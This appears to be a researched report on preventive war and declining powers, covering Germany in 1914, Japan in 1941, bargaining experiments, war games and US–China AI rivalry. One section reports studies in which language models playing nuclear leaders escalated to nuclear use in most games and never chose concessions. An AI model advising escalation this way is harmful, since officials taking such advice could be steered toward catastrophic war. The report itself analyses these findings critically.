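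Historians have argued about German motives ever since. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer claimed that German leaders had deliberately provoked the war to make Germany a world power, and Gerhard Ritter replied that they had acted defensively to save an ally. Jarausch takes a middle position, arguing that Bethmann took a calculated risk. Zelikow thinks Bethmann was trying to bolster his ally, not planning a preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg, in an essay reviewed by H-Diplo/ISSF, accepts that the war was preventive but finds that Russian and French leaders thought in similar terms. According to *Guilt or Responsibility*, recent historians mostly explain the crisis through the actions of all the powers. That view may not last, since 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes every consensus on the subject so far as short-lived.

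Both readings of Bethmann can be right, because expected decline also makes a government accept a greater risk of a war that it would not start outright. In this report's first example, peace was worth 100, war now 40 and war in ten years 10. If a chancellor sees a 50 percent chance of a later war, waiting is worth 55 to him, so he rejects a preventive attack. But suppose he can back an ally in a crisis, where success would remove the later danger and failure would mean war now. He should do so if he sees more than a 25 percent chance of success. If he expected no decline, a later war would also be worth 40, waiting would be worth 70, and he would need more than a 50 percent chance. Expected decline therefore raises the risk of war he will accept from 50 to 75 percent. This is consistent with Bethmann's refusal of a preventive strike in June and his support for Austria in July.

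Fear of Russia alone did not lead Germany to war. In Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), the historian John Röhl describes how close Europe came to a general war in December 1912. Germany had decided to back Austria-Hungary against Russia, but it withdrew its support after Britain threatened to intervene, and Austria-Hungary then left Serbia alone. In July 1914 Bethmann told the Kaiser that Britain was unlikely to join the fighting immediately. By then Bethmann was more afraid of Russia, but also more hopeful that the war would stay limited.

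### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 but could not finish the war. The United States responded with increasingly severe trade restrictions. After Japanese troops entered southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, leaving it unable to pay for American oil.

Record (2009) writes in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through because he expected a complete embargo to provoke an attack on the Dutch East Indies. State and Treasury officials refused every licence anyway, and Roosevelt did not overrule them. Japan lost about 80 percent of its oil supply and had reserves for 18 to 24 months of normal use. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war.

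Japan was also about to lose its naval advantage. In 1941 it had 320,000 tons of warships under construction to America's 900,000. Van Evera reports the fleet ratios that Japanese planners expected. The last column shows Japan's chance of winning if that chance simply followed the relative size of the two fleets.

| Date | Japanese strength for every 10 American | Implied chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
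| Late 1941 | 7 | 41% |
| 1943 | 5 | 33% |
| 1944 | 3 | 23% |

The planners thought they needed a ratio of at least 5 to 10, so in their view they would have no chance of winning in 1944. With the discount factor and war costs used earlier, a state with a 41 percent chance of winning attacks if it expects to lose more than about 7.6 percentage points in the next year. The fall of 8 points between late 1941 and 1943 is close to that limit or below it, depending on the exact dates. A fleet without fuel has no chance, so running out of oil would cut the 41 percent to zero in two years, or by about 20 points a year. On these rough figures, the embargo did much more than American shipbuilding to make war urgent in 1941.

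Japan could have ended the embargo by accepting American terms, which were to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from Indochina and China. Its first offer in November would have kept troops in parts of China for about twenty-five years. Its second offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and freedom to act in China. Morton explains in *Japan's Decision for War* that the American military wanted a temporary agreement to gain time to strengthen the Philippines. Roosevelt dropped the proposed agreement after China and Britain objected, and on 26 November he sent a reply that the Japanese treated as the end of negotiations.

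Japanese leaders also doubted that any settlement would hold. General Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, feared that the United States would use an agreement to gain strength and then attack. Record adds that Japanese leaders expected a withdrawal from China to bring demands that Japan give up Manchuria, and perhaps Korea. This is a commitment problem in Fearon's sense. The American generals' wish to buy time suggests that the fear had some basis.

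Japan's deliberations were hurried and rather poor. In late October the army's chief of staff objected to spending even four or five days on further study, and Van Evera finds no sign that the main policy conference ever seriously examined whether Japan could win. The navy minister did say on 1 November that early operations should go well but shortages would be felt in the third year. At the end of the month Tojo's predecessor, Fumimaro Konoye, asked why Japan could not do without American trade and stay at peace. Tojo replied that the result would be "gradual impoverishment". He and his colleagues hoped for a limited war in which the United States would eventually settle instead of fighting its way through a ring of fortified islands.

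Record's claim that no self-respecting Japanese leader could have accepted the American terms seems too strong. The terms did not touch Japan's home islands, and leaving China would have ended a war that Japan was failing to win. In 1989, Gorbachev gave up the Eastern European empire his country had relied on since 1945, though he had nuclear weapons to fall back on.

The embargo gave Japan a deadline, whether or not Roosevelt intended one. Some writers claim that he goaded Japan into attacking so that he could enter the war in Europe, but an article in Prologue Magazine finds no support for this in the archives.

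### How a rising state can face a closing window

Neither Germany nor Japan looked like a declining power compared with its position a generation earlier. A 2018 essay in The American Interest argues that a dissatisfied state is most dangerous when it peaks after a long rise but before getting what it wanted. By then its leaders have promised the public greatness and can no longer expect to deliver it by waiting.

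Levy defines decline by a state's military balance with a particular enemy, which can worsen while the state's economy grows. Before 1914, Germany's economy was growing faster than Britain's, but Russia was building an army too large for Germany to match. By 1941, Japan had been expanding for ten years, but it relied on fuel bought from the United States, the country most opposed to its expansion.

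A state can also create its own window of opportunity by arming first. Suppose two rivals each have 100 units of military strength, but one has 50 percent more industry. The state with less industry arms first and doubles its strength to 200. If its chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined strength, that chance rises from 50 to 67 percent. Its rival then arms to 300, and the chance drops to 40 percent. This can happen even if the first state's economy is growing faster than its rival's.

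Nazi Germany went to war while it held a military lead that Hitler expected to lose. In 1930 Britain and France together spent six times as much on their armed forces as Germany did. By 1937–38 Germany was spending twice as much as the two combined, although their combined share of world manufacturing was about one and a half times Germany's. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that conditions would be less favourable in two or three years. He would probably have started a major war anyway, but this expectation affected when he did it.

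Van Evera argues that leaders imagine such windows more often than they have them. He lists ten that were unreal or too small to exploit successfully, including Germany's in 1914 and Japan's in 1941, and three preventive wars that succeeded: Japan's against Russia in 1904, Israel's in 1967 and the United States' against Iraq in 1991. But the ten include Germany's attack on France in 1940, which succeeded completely in six weeks and looks like a failure only because of what Germany did next. Even so, the record gives a government little reason to trust its estimate that it can win now but not later.

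### Attacks that governments discussed and refused

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviets could build a large arsenal. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech starting a war for the sake of peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. The air force then suspended the head of its war college for similar remarks.

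American defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, which gave the United States a large but temporary advantage. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a message to his secretary of state whether the country had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. But his government explicitly rejected preventive war in a policy paper in late 1954.

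The Americans held back for several reasons. They expected the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States but not overtake it, so they did not fear for their country's independence. Soviet policy softened after Stalin died in March 1953, which made a later war seem less certain. Their allies would have opposed an attack and suffered most from the Soviet response. Eisenhower also thought even victory would be terrible, remarking that "the only thing worse than losing a global war is winning one."

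Eisenhower's remark about cost fits the bargaining model. Suppose the American chance of winning was 90 percent and falling by 8 points a year. With war costs of 0.1 a year, as in the earlier example, the United States would attack. If the costs were 0.7, it would need 92 percent of that year's pie to stay at peace, which its rival could only just offer.

The preventive motive still affected policy. In 1950–51, while American officials thought their forces were weak, they planned only a mild response if the Soviets attacked Berlin, but from 1952 they planned to respond with general war. Van Evera concludes that a window of this size can lead a state to risk war but not to start it.

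The Soviet Union considered an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1969. China had tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but it still had few weapons and could not reliably reach Moscow with them. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. That August a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear sites.

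The Americans did not encourage a Soviet attack on China. President Nixon had already told his advisers that a Chinese defeat would harm American interests, and in September a senior State Department official said publicly that a major Sino-Soviet war would deeply concern the United States. A few days later the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport. Border talks began in October.

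The Soviet Union may have threatened China mainly to make it negotiate, so it is uncertain how close Moscow came to attacking. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister wanted to remove the Chinese threat for good, while another senior officer warned that a few bombs would not defeat such a large country. A strike might also have missed some of China's weapons. China's agreement to talk probably also helped prevent an attack, because it meant Moscow's threats had achieved something without war.

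### What separated the wars from the peaceful declines

The table compares the states that fought with those that refused to attack and those that retrenched. Its entries describe what leaders believed at the time, as far as the evidence shows.

| Case | Expected shift | Allies | Core territory at stake | Hope of quick success | Nuclear weapons | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
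| Germany, 1914 | About three years | One, weakening | Only in a later war | Yes | None | War |
| Austria-Hungary, 1914 | Already under way | Germany | Yes, its South Slav lands | Yes, against Serbia | None | War |
| Japan, 1941 | About two years | Germany and Italy, far away | No | Yes, in the first stage | None | War |
| United States, 1949–54 | A few years, to parity | Many, opposed to attack | No | No | Both sides | Refused |
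| Soviet Union, 1969 | A few years | Little help against China | Border areas | Doubtful | Both sides | Refused |
| Britain, 1895–1907 | Decades | Japan, then France and Russia | No | No, against America | None | Gave way to America |
| Russia, 1905–09 | Already happened | France, then Britain | No | No | None | Made concessions |
| Soviet Union, 1985–91 | Decades | Few useful ones | Yes, by 1990 | No | Both sides | Withdrew |

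Most of the powers that went to war were declining faster than those that retrenched. Germany and Japan expected to lose their chance of winning within about three years, whereas Britain could adjust over decades. Russia after 1905 had already lost so much power that an attack could not have prevented the loss. But the United States and the Soviet Union also faced fairly fast shifts when they refused to attack, so speed cannot fully explain why some powers fought and others did not.

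Leaders hoped for quick success in all eight cases, although this is partly because people who want a war tend to persuade themselves that it will go well. Some of them needed quick success more than they expected it. Japan's leaders barely examined whether it was likely, and Moltke wanted war in 1914 even though he warned that it would ruin European civilisation for decades.

The states in the table that fought had no nuclear weapons, and neither did their enemies. That is encouraging, but the United States rejected preventive war in the early 1950s mainly for reasons other than nuclear deterrence, which was still weak because the Soviet Union had few bombs and could hardly reach American cities. It is also unclear whether protecting core territory makes a state fight, since Japan fought to keep conquests and the Soviet Union let parts of its own territory go.

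Allies let Britain withdraw safely, but in 1914 German support emboldened Austria-Hungary, and the fear of losing Austria-Hungary emboldened Germany. The table cannot show how much each condition matters, since it has only eight cases, all chosen because their outcomes were known.

### Why a few wars can outweigh many peaceful declines

By MacDonald and Parent's lowest count, one of eighteen declines included a war near the time the power lost rank. If that war were as deadly as the First World War, which killed about nine million soldiers, the eighteen declines would average half a million military deaths each, even if no soldiers died in the other seventeen. The First World War killed roughly four hundred times as many soldiers as died on the British side in the South African War.

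Cutting the risk of a war that size by one percentage point would save an average of 90,000 soldiers in each decline. A finding that most declining powers retrench is therefore not enough to judge how much to worry about them, because most of the expected deaths come from the few that go to war.

Nuclear weapons widen the gap between how often such wars happen and how much harm they do. If they reduced the chance of war from one in eighteen to one in a hundred but raised the deaths to 100 million, the expected toll would be a million deaths per decline, twice as many as before. A century without such a war would be quite likely even if the risk of one outweighed every other harm from decline.

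Not all the wars in these figures should be attributed to decline, since the count includes any war fought around the time a power lost rank, whatever its cause. The right measure is the risk that decline adds, which is smaller than the total risk and much harder to estimate.

Advocates of preventive war can use the same arithmetic. If an attack now would kill one million people and a later war would kill nine million, attacking saves lives whenever the chance of the later war exceeds about 11 percent. The weak point in this argument is the estimate of one million. Bethmann hoped for a local war in the Balkans and Tojo for a limited one in the Pacific, but both wars grew far larger. A government considering such an attack has to allow for the possibility that it will start the war it fears, when that war might otherwise never have happened.

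The argument from severity is more useful to a rising state deciding how hard to press a declining rival, because small concessions can be worth making to avoid a small chance of disaster. The temporary agreement that Roosevelt dropped in November 1941 would have lasted about three months and given Japan a little oil. It would have hurt China's morale, and Japan might well have refused it. But Van Evera thinks the war might never have happened if the United States and Japan had stayed at peace until the spring of 1942, because Japan's plans depended on a German victory in Europe, which by then no longer looked certain.

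## Experiments, policy exercises and simulated crises

Experiments let researchers change one condition and hold the rest fixed, which they cannot do with historical cases, for example by slowing Russia's railway programme before 1914. But the stakes are small, the roles are artificial, and the players usually choose from options that the designer wrote.

### Bargaining for money while power shifts

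*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) reports the most direct test of Fearon's model, an experiment with 72 students. Two anonymous players divide a dollar in each round. The rising player proposes a split, and the declining player accepts or rejects it. If the declining player rejects it, each player loses 20 cents and a computer draws a winner, who takes the whole dollar in that round and every later one. The declining player has a 70 percent chance of winning a draw in the first round, but only 30 percent from the second round on.

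Tingley gave the game a 30 percent chance of continuing after each round for half the students and a 70 percent chance for the other half. These probabilities give average lengths of 1.4 and 3.3 rounds.

In the long game, fighting at once is worth about $2.13 to the declining player. Accepting a first offer of the entire dollar is worth only $1.56, because the later offers will be poor, so the declining player should reject any offer. In the short game, fighting is worth 80 cents, and accepting a first offer of 73 cents or more is worth at least as much, so the rising player should offer exactly 73 cents. The theory predicts that the players will always fight in the long game and never in the short one.

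Each student played the 11 others in the session, and then the whole group did it again.

| First-round offers | Rejected in the short game | Rejected in the long game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory's prediction | 0% | 100% |
| All offers, first run | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second run | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, first run | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, second run | 35% | 61% |

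The length of the game had the predicted effect among the better offers, but the effect was far smaller than the theory implies. Across all offers, there was no real difference in the first run, and the 12-point difference in the second was only weakly significant.

The students fought too often in the short game, mostly because the proposers offered too little. In the second run, proposers offered 63 cents on average, which a declining player who expects poor offers later should reject. Even an offer of 70 cents is worth about 3 cents less to that player than fighting.

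In the long game, the students fought too little. A student who accepted 80 cents gave up about 77 cents on average, unless the rising player was generous later. Accepting was worthwhile only if the rising player kept offering at least 57 cents a round, when 24 would have been enough. Some students may have trusted their opponents to keep making such offers, though a promise to do so is worthless in Fearon's model. Others may have disliked gambling or misunderstood the game.

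With practice, the students played closer to what the theory predicts. Tingley also ran the long game with a class on game theory, and students who played after a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject the first offer than those who played before it. The uncertainty range is wide, from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely, so this is only a hint. It is slightly worrying because it suggests that people who understand the commitment problem better may fight more.

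It is unclear which run more closely resembles a real government. The first seems the better guide because leaders rarely get to practise a power transition, but leaders also have staffs and months or years to think.

Tingley varied how long the players expected to deal with each other but kept the power shift fixed at 40 points. The experiment therefore does not test whether slow shifts are safer than fast ones, and a 40-point shift in one round is far faster than an ordinary economic decline. More than a third of the students in the long game still accepted the first offer, so a shift that makes war the better choice in theory does not always lead to war.

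In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek separated Fearon's two explanations for war, commitment problems and private information, and found that a commitment problem sharply increased conflict. Once power was shifting, it made no significant difference whether players also had private information. The article compares the laboratory result with Japan's decision in 1941. Quek's earlier dissertation, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), combined experiments with the study of East Asian wars.

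Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high costs of fighting almost eliminated the wars that a power shift would otherwise cause, provided that the rising player's first offer was large enough. This fits the bargaining models well, including their implication that the high cost of war does not protect a rising state that offers too little.

The main strength of these studies is random assignment. In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned the conditions that create the problem, so participants' personal differences cannot explain the differences in how they bargained. Historians studying Britain and Germany cannot do this. Together, the experiments make it hard to dismiss the commitment problem as purely theoretical.

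These experiments cannot show how often real leaders would fight. Tingley's students earned an average of $17 in the short game and $24 in the long one, including a $10 show-up fee, so losing a war cost them little money. They played without any mention of countries or conflict. The declining player also had no allies, no distant commitments to give up and no way to slow the rival's rise, so retrenchment was impossible. The experiments compare war with concession, which is only part of the choice declining powers face.

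### What citizens say about rising rivals

Survey experiments have the opposite weakness. They describe a political situation in detail, but nobody pays anything for a bad answer.

In one experiment, respondents considered a territorial dispute from the position of either a declining or a rising power. Some also read about earlier public commitments to the existing division of the territory. The respondents proposed a response for the United States and explained it in their own words. Their answers differed between these conditions in ways that behavioural research predicts, which supports Levy's suggestion that psychology affects how people respond to decline. But respondents gave widely varying reasons for their choices, so there is probably no single "psychology of decline" that a government could rely on.

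In 2010, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American respondents whether they supported attacking a country developing nuclear weapons. Support for a strike was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy. The result suggests that the public's reaction to a sudden shift in power depends on which country is rising as well as how fast. Britain's trust in the United States around 1900 looks similar, though ministers rather than voters made that policy.

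Both studies concern a single dispute and provide little evidence about whether voters would accept the years of smaller budgets and closed bases that retrenchment usually involves. Officials may also answer differently from the public. Tingley notes that earlier research found more support for preventive war among conservatives, and that military officers and students look for different information when making decisions about conflict. He sees no reason why these differences would reverse his results, but they could easily change the rate of fighting.

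### Experts facing a sudden Chinese lead in AI

In some policy exercises, participants now consider how the United States would react if it were about to lose its lead in artificial intelligence. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants act as a committee of the National Security Council, which advises the American president on security, and recommend a response to a crisis.

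*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after passing a threshold that it claims represents AGI.

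The participants disagreed about what to do largely because they disagreed about what effects AGI would have. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required skipping the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Participants who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

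Bargaining theory would predict this pattern, because a lasting first-mover advantage is a large and sudden shift in power, and an accident that threatens humanity would harm both sides. The participants' disagreement about whether a closing window existed is new. German generals in 1914 could at least name the year in which Russia's railways would be finished. RAND's participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage, which seems sensible, since so much of their advice depended on the answer.

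The participants formed these beliefs themselves, so the beliefs may not have caused the recommendations. Someone who already favours confronting China may be more inclined to believe that a first-mover advantage would last. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that the advantage lasts and the other half that it fades within months. The term "aggressive" was also fairly broad, and included steps short of an attack that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

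Rich Girven writes in RAND's newsletter on the subject that the goal of the series is preparedness, not prediction. The exercises help identify questions that a real committee would get stuck on. They are much less useful for estimating what it would decide, because the participants do not face the consequences of China's response.

A longer-running exercise, Intelligence Rising, lets players act out possible AI futures. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games over four years. They report that races destabilised the simulated world, that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks, and that company and national interests were hard to align. The study covers many more games than Two Moonshots, but its evidence is the facilitators' observations. The game's rules also determine how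 dangerous a race is, so they may partly explain why races were destabilising.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind popular chatbots) play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

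On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Eight options were concessions, starting with symbolic gestures of restraint, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action the models took was returning their forces to their starting positions, which they chose 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

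There are good reasons to think this result mostly reflects how the game works rather than how leaders think. If it did show how leaders think, it would seriously weaken the argument that declining powers accommodate.

In Payne's game, the side that acts more aggressively gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side wins outright if its lead in territory grows large enough, and otherwise the side with more territory wins when time runs out. Destruction weakens a player's forces for later turns but does not otherwise count against the winner. The rules therefore leave out the shared loss that makes concession worthwhile in the bargaining models, and a player who concedes gives up territory and gets nothing back. The models playing the game could not see the numbers attached to each option, but they could see how much territory they held, and in one scenario they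 were told that whoever held more at the deadline would take everything.

The instructions also discouraged restraint. In the games about a power transition, the model playing the declining state read that appearing weak would "accelerate your decline" and that backing down would set off challenges around the world. Claude then explained its nuclear threats by saying that a declining hegemon could not risk appearing weak. Payne counts such reasoning as strong support for the theory that declining powers fight to keep their status, but Claude was largely repeating its instructions. The instructions also present the worldwide challenges as certain, although there is little historical evidence for such a reaction.

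Payne offers two other explanations: training may make it easier for models to learn escalation than surrender, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Either could be true, but in this game their effects cannot be separated from those of the rules.

One of the games also looks more like accommodation than the count suggests. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played a scenario about the credibility of alliances, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. One side slowly lost territory throughout and said it aimed to avoid a conventional fight on its opponent's terms. It never chose an option labelled as a concession, but it accepted gradual losses, much as a slowly declining state does in the bargaining models. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and finished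 in 16 turns. The choice of model made a large difference, although this comparison rests on one game per pairing.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, and its highest level of escalation was typically moving nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its highest level was typically between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. This resembles the effect of a closing window of opportunity on leaders in 1914 and 1941. But the scenarios with deadlines also included a feared first strike and an attempt to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

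The sample is also small. Only three models played, and although they made about 650 choices, choices within a game depend on each other. If the 21 games are treated as the independent observations, seeing no concession in any of them is compatible with one occurring in up to 16 percent of games.

Human players sometimes give way in a comparable crisis. A report in The Republic of Agora (2024) describes a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The invasion was failing in twelve games, and in seven of those the Chinese team recommended using nuclear weapons. The American teams then responded in four ways.

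| American response | Games | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrew from the conflict | 2 | China kept an enclave on Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept an enclave on Taiwan |
| Attacked targets such as cities | 3 | Global catastrophe |
| Used nuclear weapons against Chinese military operations | 1 | Return to the position before the war |

Two withdrawals in seven is a small number, and the report warns against treating its results as probabilities. But they show that people playing these roles can see backing down as a real option, even after a nuclear threat. Less reassuringly, most of the Chinese teams preferred a nuclear gamble to defeat, as GPT-5.2 did when time was short.

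A fairer comparison gives people and language models the same crisis. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did this with a confrontation between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the scenario was worded. These findings are a reason not to use models in place of leaders when estimating how declining powers behave. They matter more directly if governments start taking advice from such systems, because an official who describes a rival's rise as a last chance to act may get back a plan for doing so.

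Payne has published the code, so other researchers can test how much the rules matter. They could subtract the damage from both sides' scores, delete the warnings about looking weak, and see whether the eight concessions still go unused.

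## A state that is losing its lead in AI

Participants in the RAND exercises were told plainly that China might reach AGI within a year. A real government may struggle to tell whether it is losing its lead, because it can be ahead in one part of AI and behind in another. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) splits the competition into five races, including AGI, military use and adoption across the economy, and argues that a country could lose the race to AGI and still pull ahead later.

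A lead in AI could mean having the best models, the most chips to train and run them, the widest use of AI in business and government, or the best AI in the armed forces. The historical cases concern national power, which depends mostly on adoption and military use, but most public comparisons measure model quality.

### How large the American lead is

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, compares the scores of the best American and Chinese models. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Chinese models trailed by 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October.

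Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, this is also roughly a comparison between countries. The research group Epoch AI found that these models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December.

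| Date | Comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year before May 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | 10–15% |
| June 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | 6% |
| October 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | About 3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 index points |
| 3 December 2026 | Closed frontier and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The gap between American and Chinese models may be about to widen again. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) describes two quiet months for Chinese models before K3.1 Pro, while American companies released one leading model after another. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. These comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

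The American advantage in chips seems more secure. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence say that American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese labs rely on efficiency. There is no comparable, regularly updated measure of AI adoption or military use.

Both governments could therefore believe that they are losing ground. Washington can see its lead shrinking, while Beijing may worry that what remains of that lead will suddenly grow. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that a small lead could expand rapidly once AI automates AI research. If research became ten times faster on both sides, a 93-day lag would equal about two and a half years of progress at the earlier speed. But IAPS also argues that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI remains nearly as good as America's. If the United States lost its lead, it would at first fall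 only to parity, but China might face a dominant rival if it fell far behind.

### What retrenchment and accommodation would involve

A state retrenching in AI would stop trying to lead in everything. It might let its rival pay for the most expensive training runs and spend its own money on adoption or on defending its networks. A state that can copy the leader within months could lose little by doing this. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to put the technology to better use.

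Burden shifting would mean pooling chips, data centres and researchers with allies. Accommodation would mean accepting parity, or agreeing with the rival to limit what each side builds or how it uses AI. Such limits are hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see each side's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. This would be a modest form of accommodation, because it would give the rival a say in the rules without limiting how powerful its AI becomes.

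*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI infrastructure more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. This is not strictly retrenchment, because it could easily cost more than it saves. But a government that expected to survive losing the race would have less reason to treat winning it as a vital interest.

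### When leaders might attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025) applies the theory of preventive war to AGI. Its framework has four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger, as in Fearon's model.

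Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, quotes a study's main finding in his newsletter *Import AI 430*: an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to develop it. The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a lagging state still has time to catch up.

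Suppose leaders fear losing everything they value to a rival's AI project. An attack may stop the project, but it may also start a war in which they lose everything anyway. If it does neither, the original danger remains. The table gives the chance of ruin from the rival's AI above which attacking looks better than waiting.

| Chance that an attack stops the project | Chance that it starts a ruinous war | Leaders attack if they put the danger above |
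| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 25% | 50% | 80% |

On these invented figures, an attack makes sense only if leaders are quite pessimistic. Burdette and Demelash likewise conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The table also shows why they recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Halving an attack's chance of success raises the first threshold from 33 to 50 percent, without any threat of retaliation.

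They also find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, plausibly because a state with AGI could attack more effectively and with less fear of retaliation. If its attack had an 80 percent chance of success and only a 5 percent chance of starting a ruinous war, the threshold would fall to about 6 percent. The monopolist would probably lose less from a rival building AGI than this example assumes, since that might only restore parity. But if its monopoly were likely to be brief, it might be tempted to attack while it still had the advantage, as some Americans were after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The United States has no such monopoly while Chinese models are three months behind.

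In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and argued that the prospect of sabotage could deter such bids. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places these three at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and his colleagues at the low end.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in RAND's series on AGI, objects that the threat is not credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. These objections are convincing against large open strikes, but less so against covert sabotage, which might aim only to delay the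 other side. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game and finds that both sides sabotage each other if they play only once. Adding shared risks to the game, such as misuse of AI or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

MacDonald and Parent's counts are of very little use for studying sabotage, because a declining power that quietly damaged its rival's laboratories for years would appear in their data as having avoided war, and perhaps as having retrenched.

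### Whether falling behind would be ruinous

Fearon now argues that AGI would do little to create a commitment problem between nuclear powers. To undo nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its enemy or a near-perfect defence, and Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together beforehand. If it needed only a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, they would all work 37 percent of the time. Some failures might not matter, but an attacker could not know its odds of success, and the defender could add decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them.

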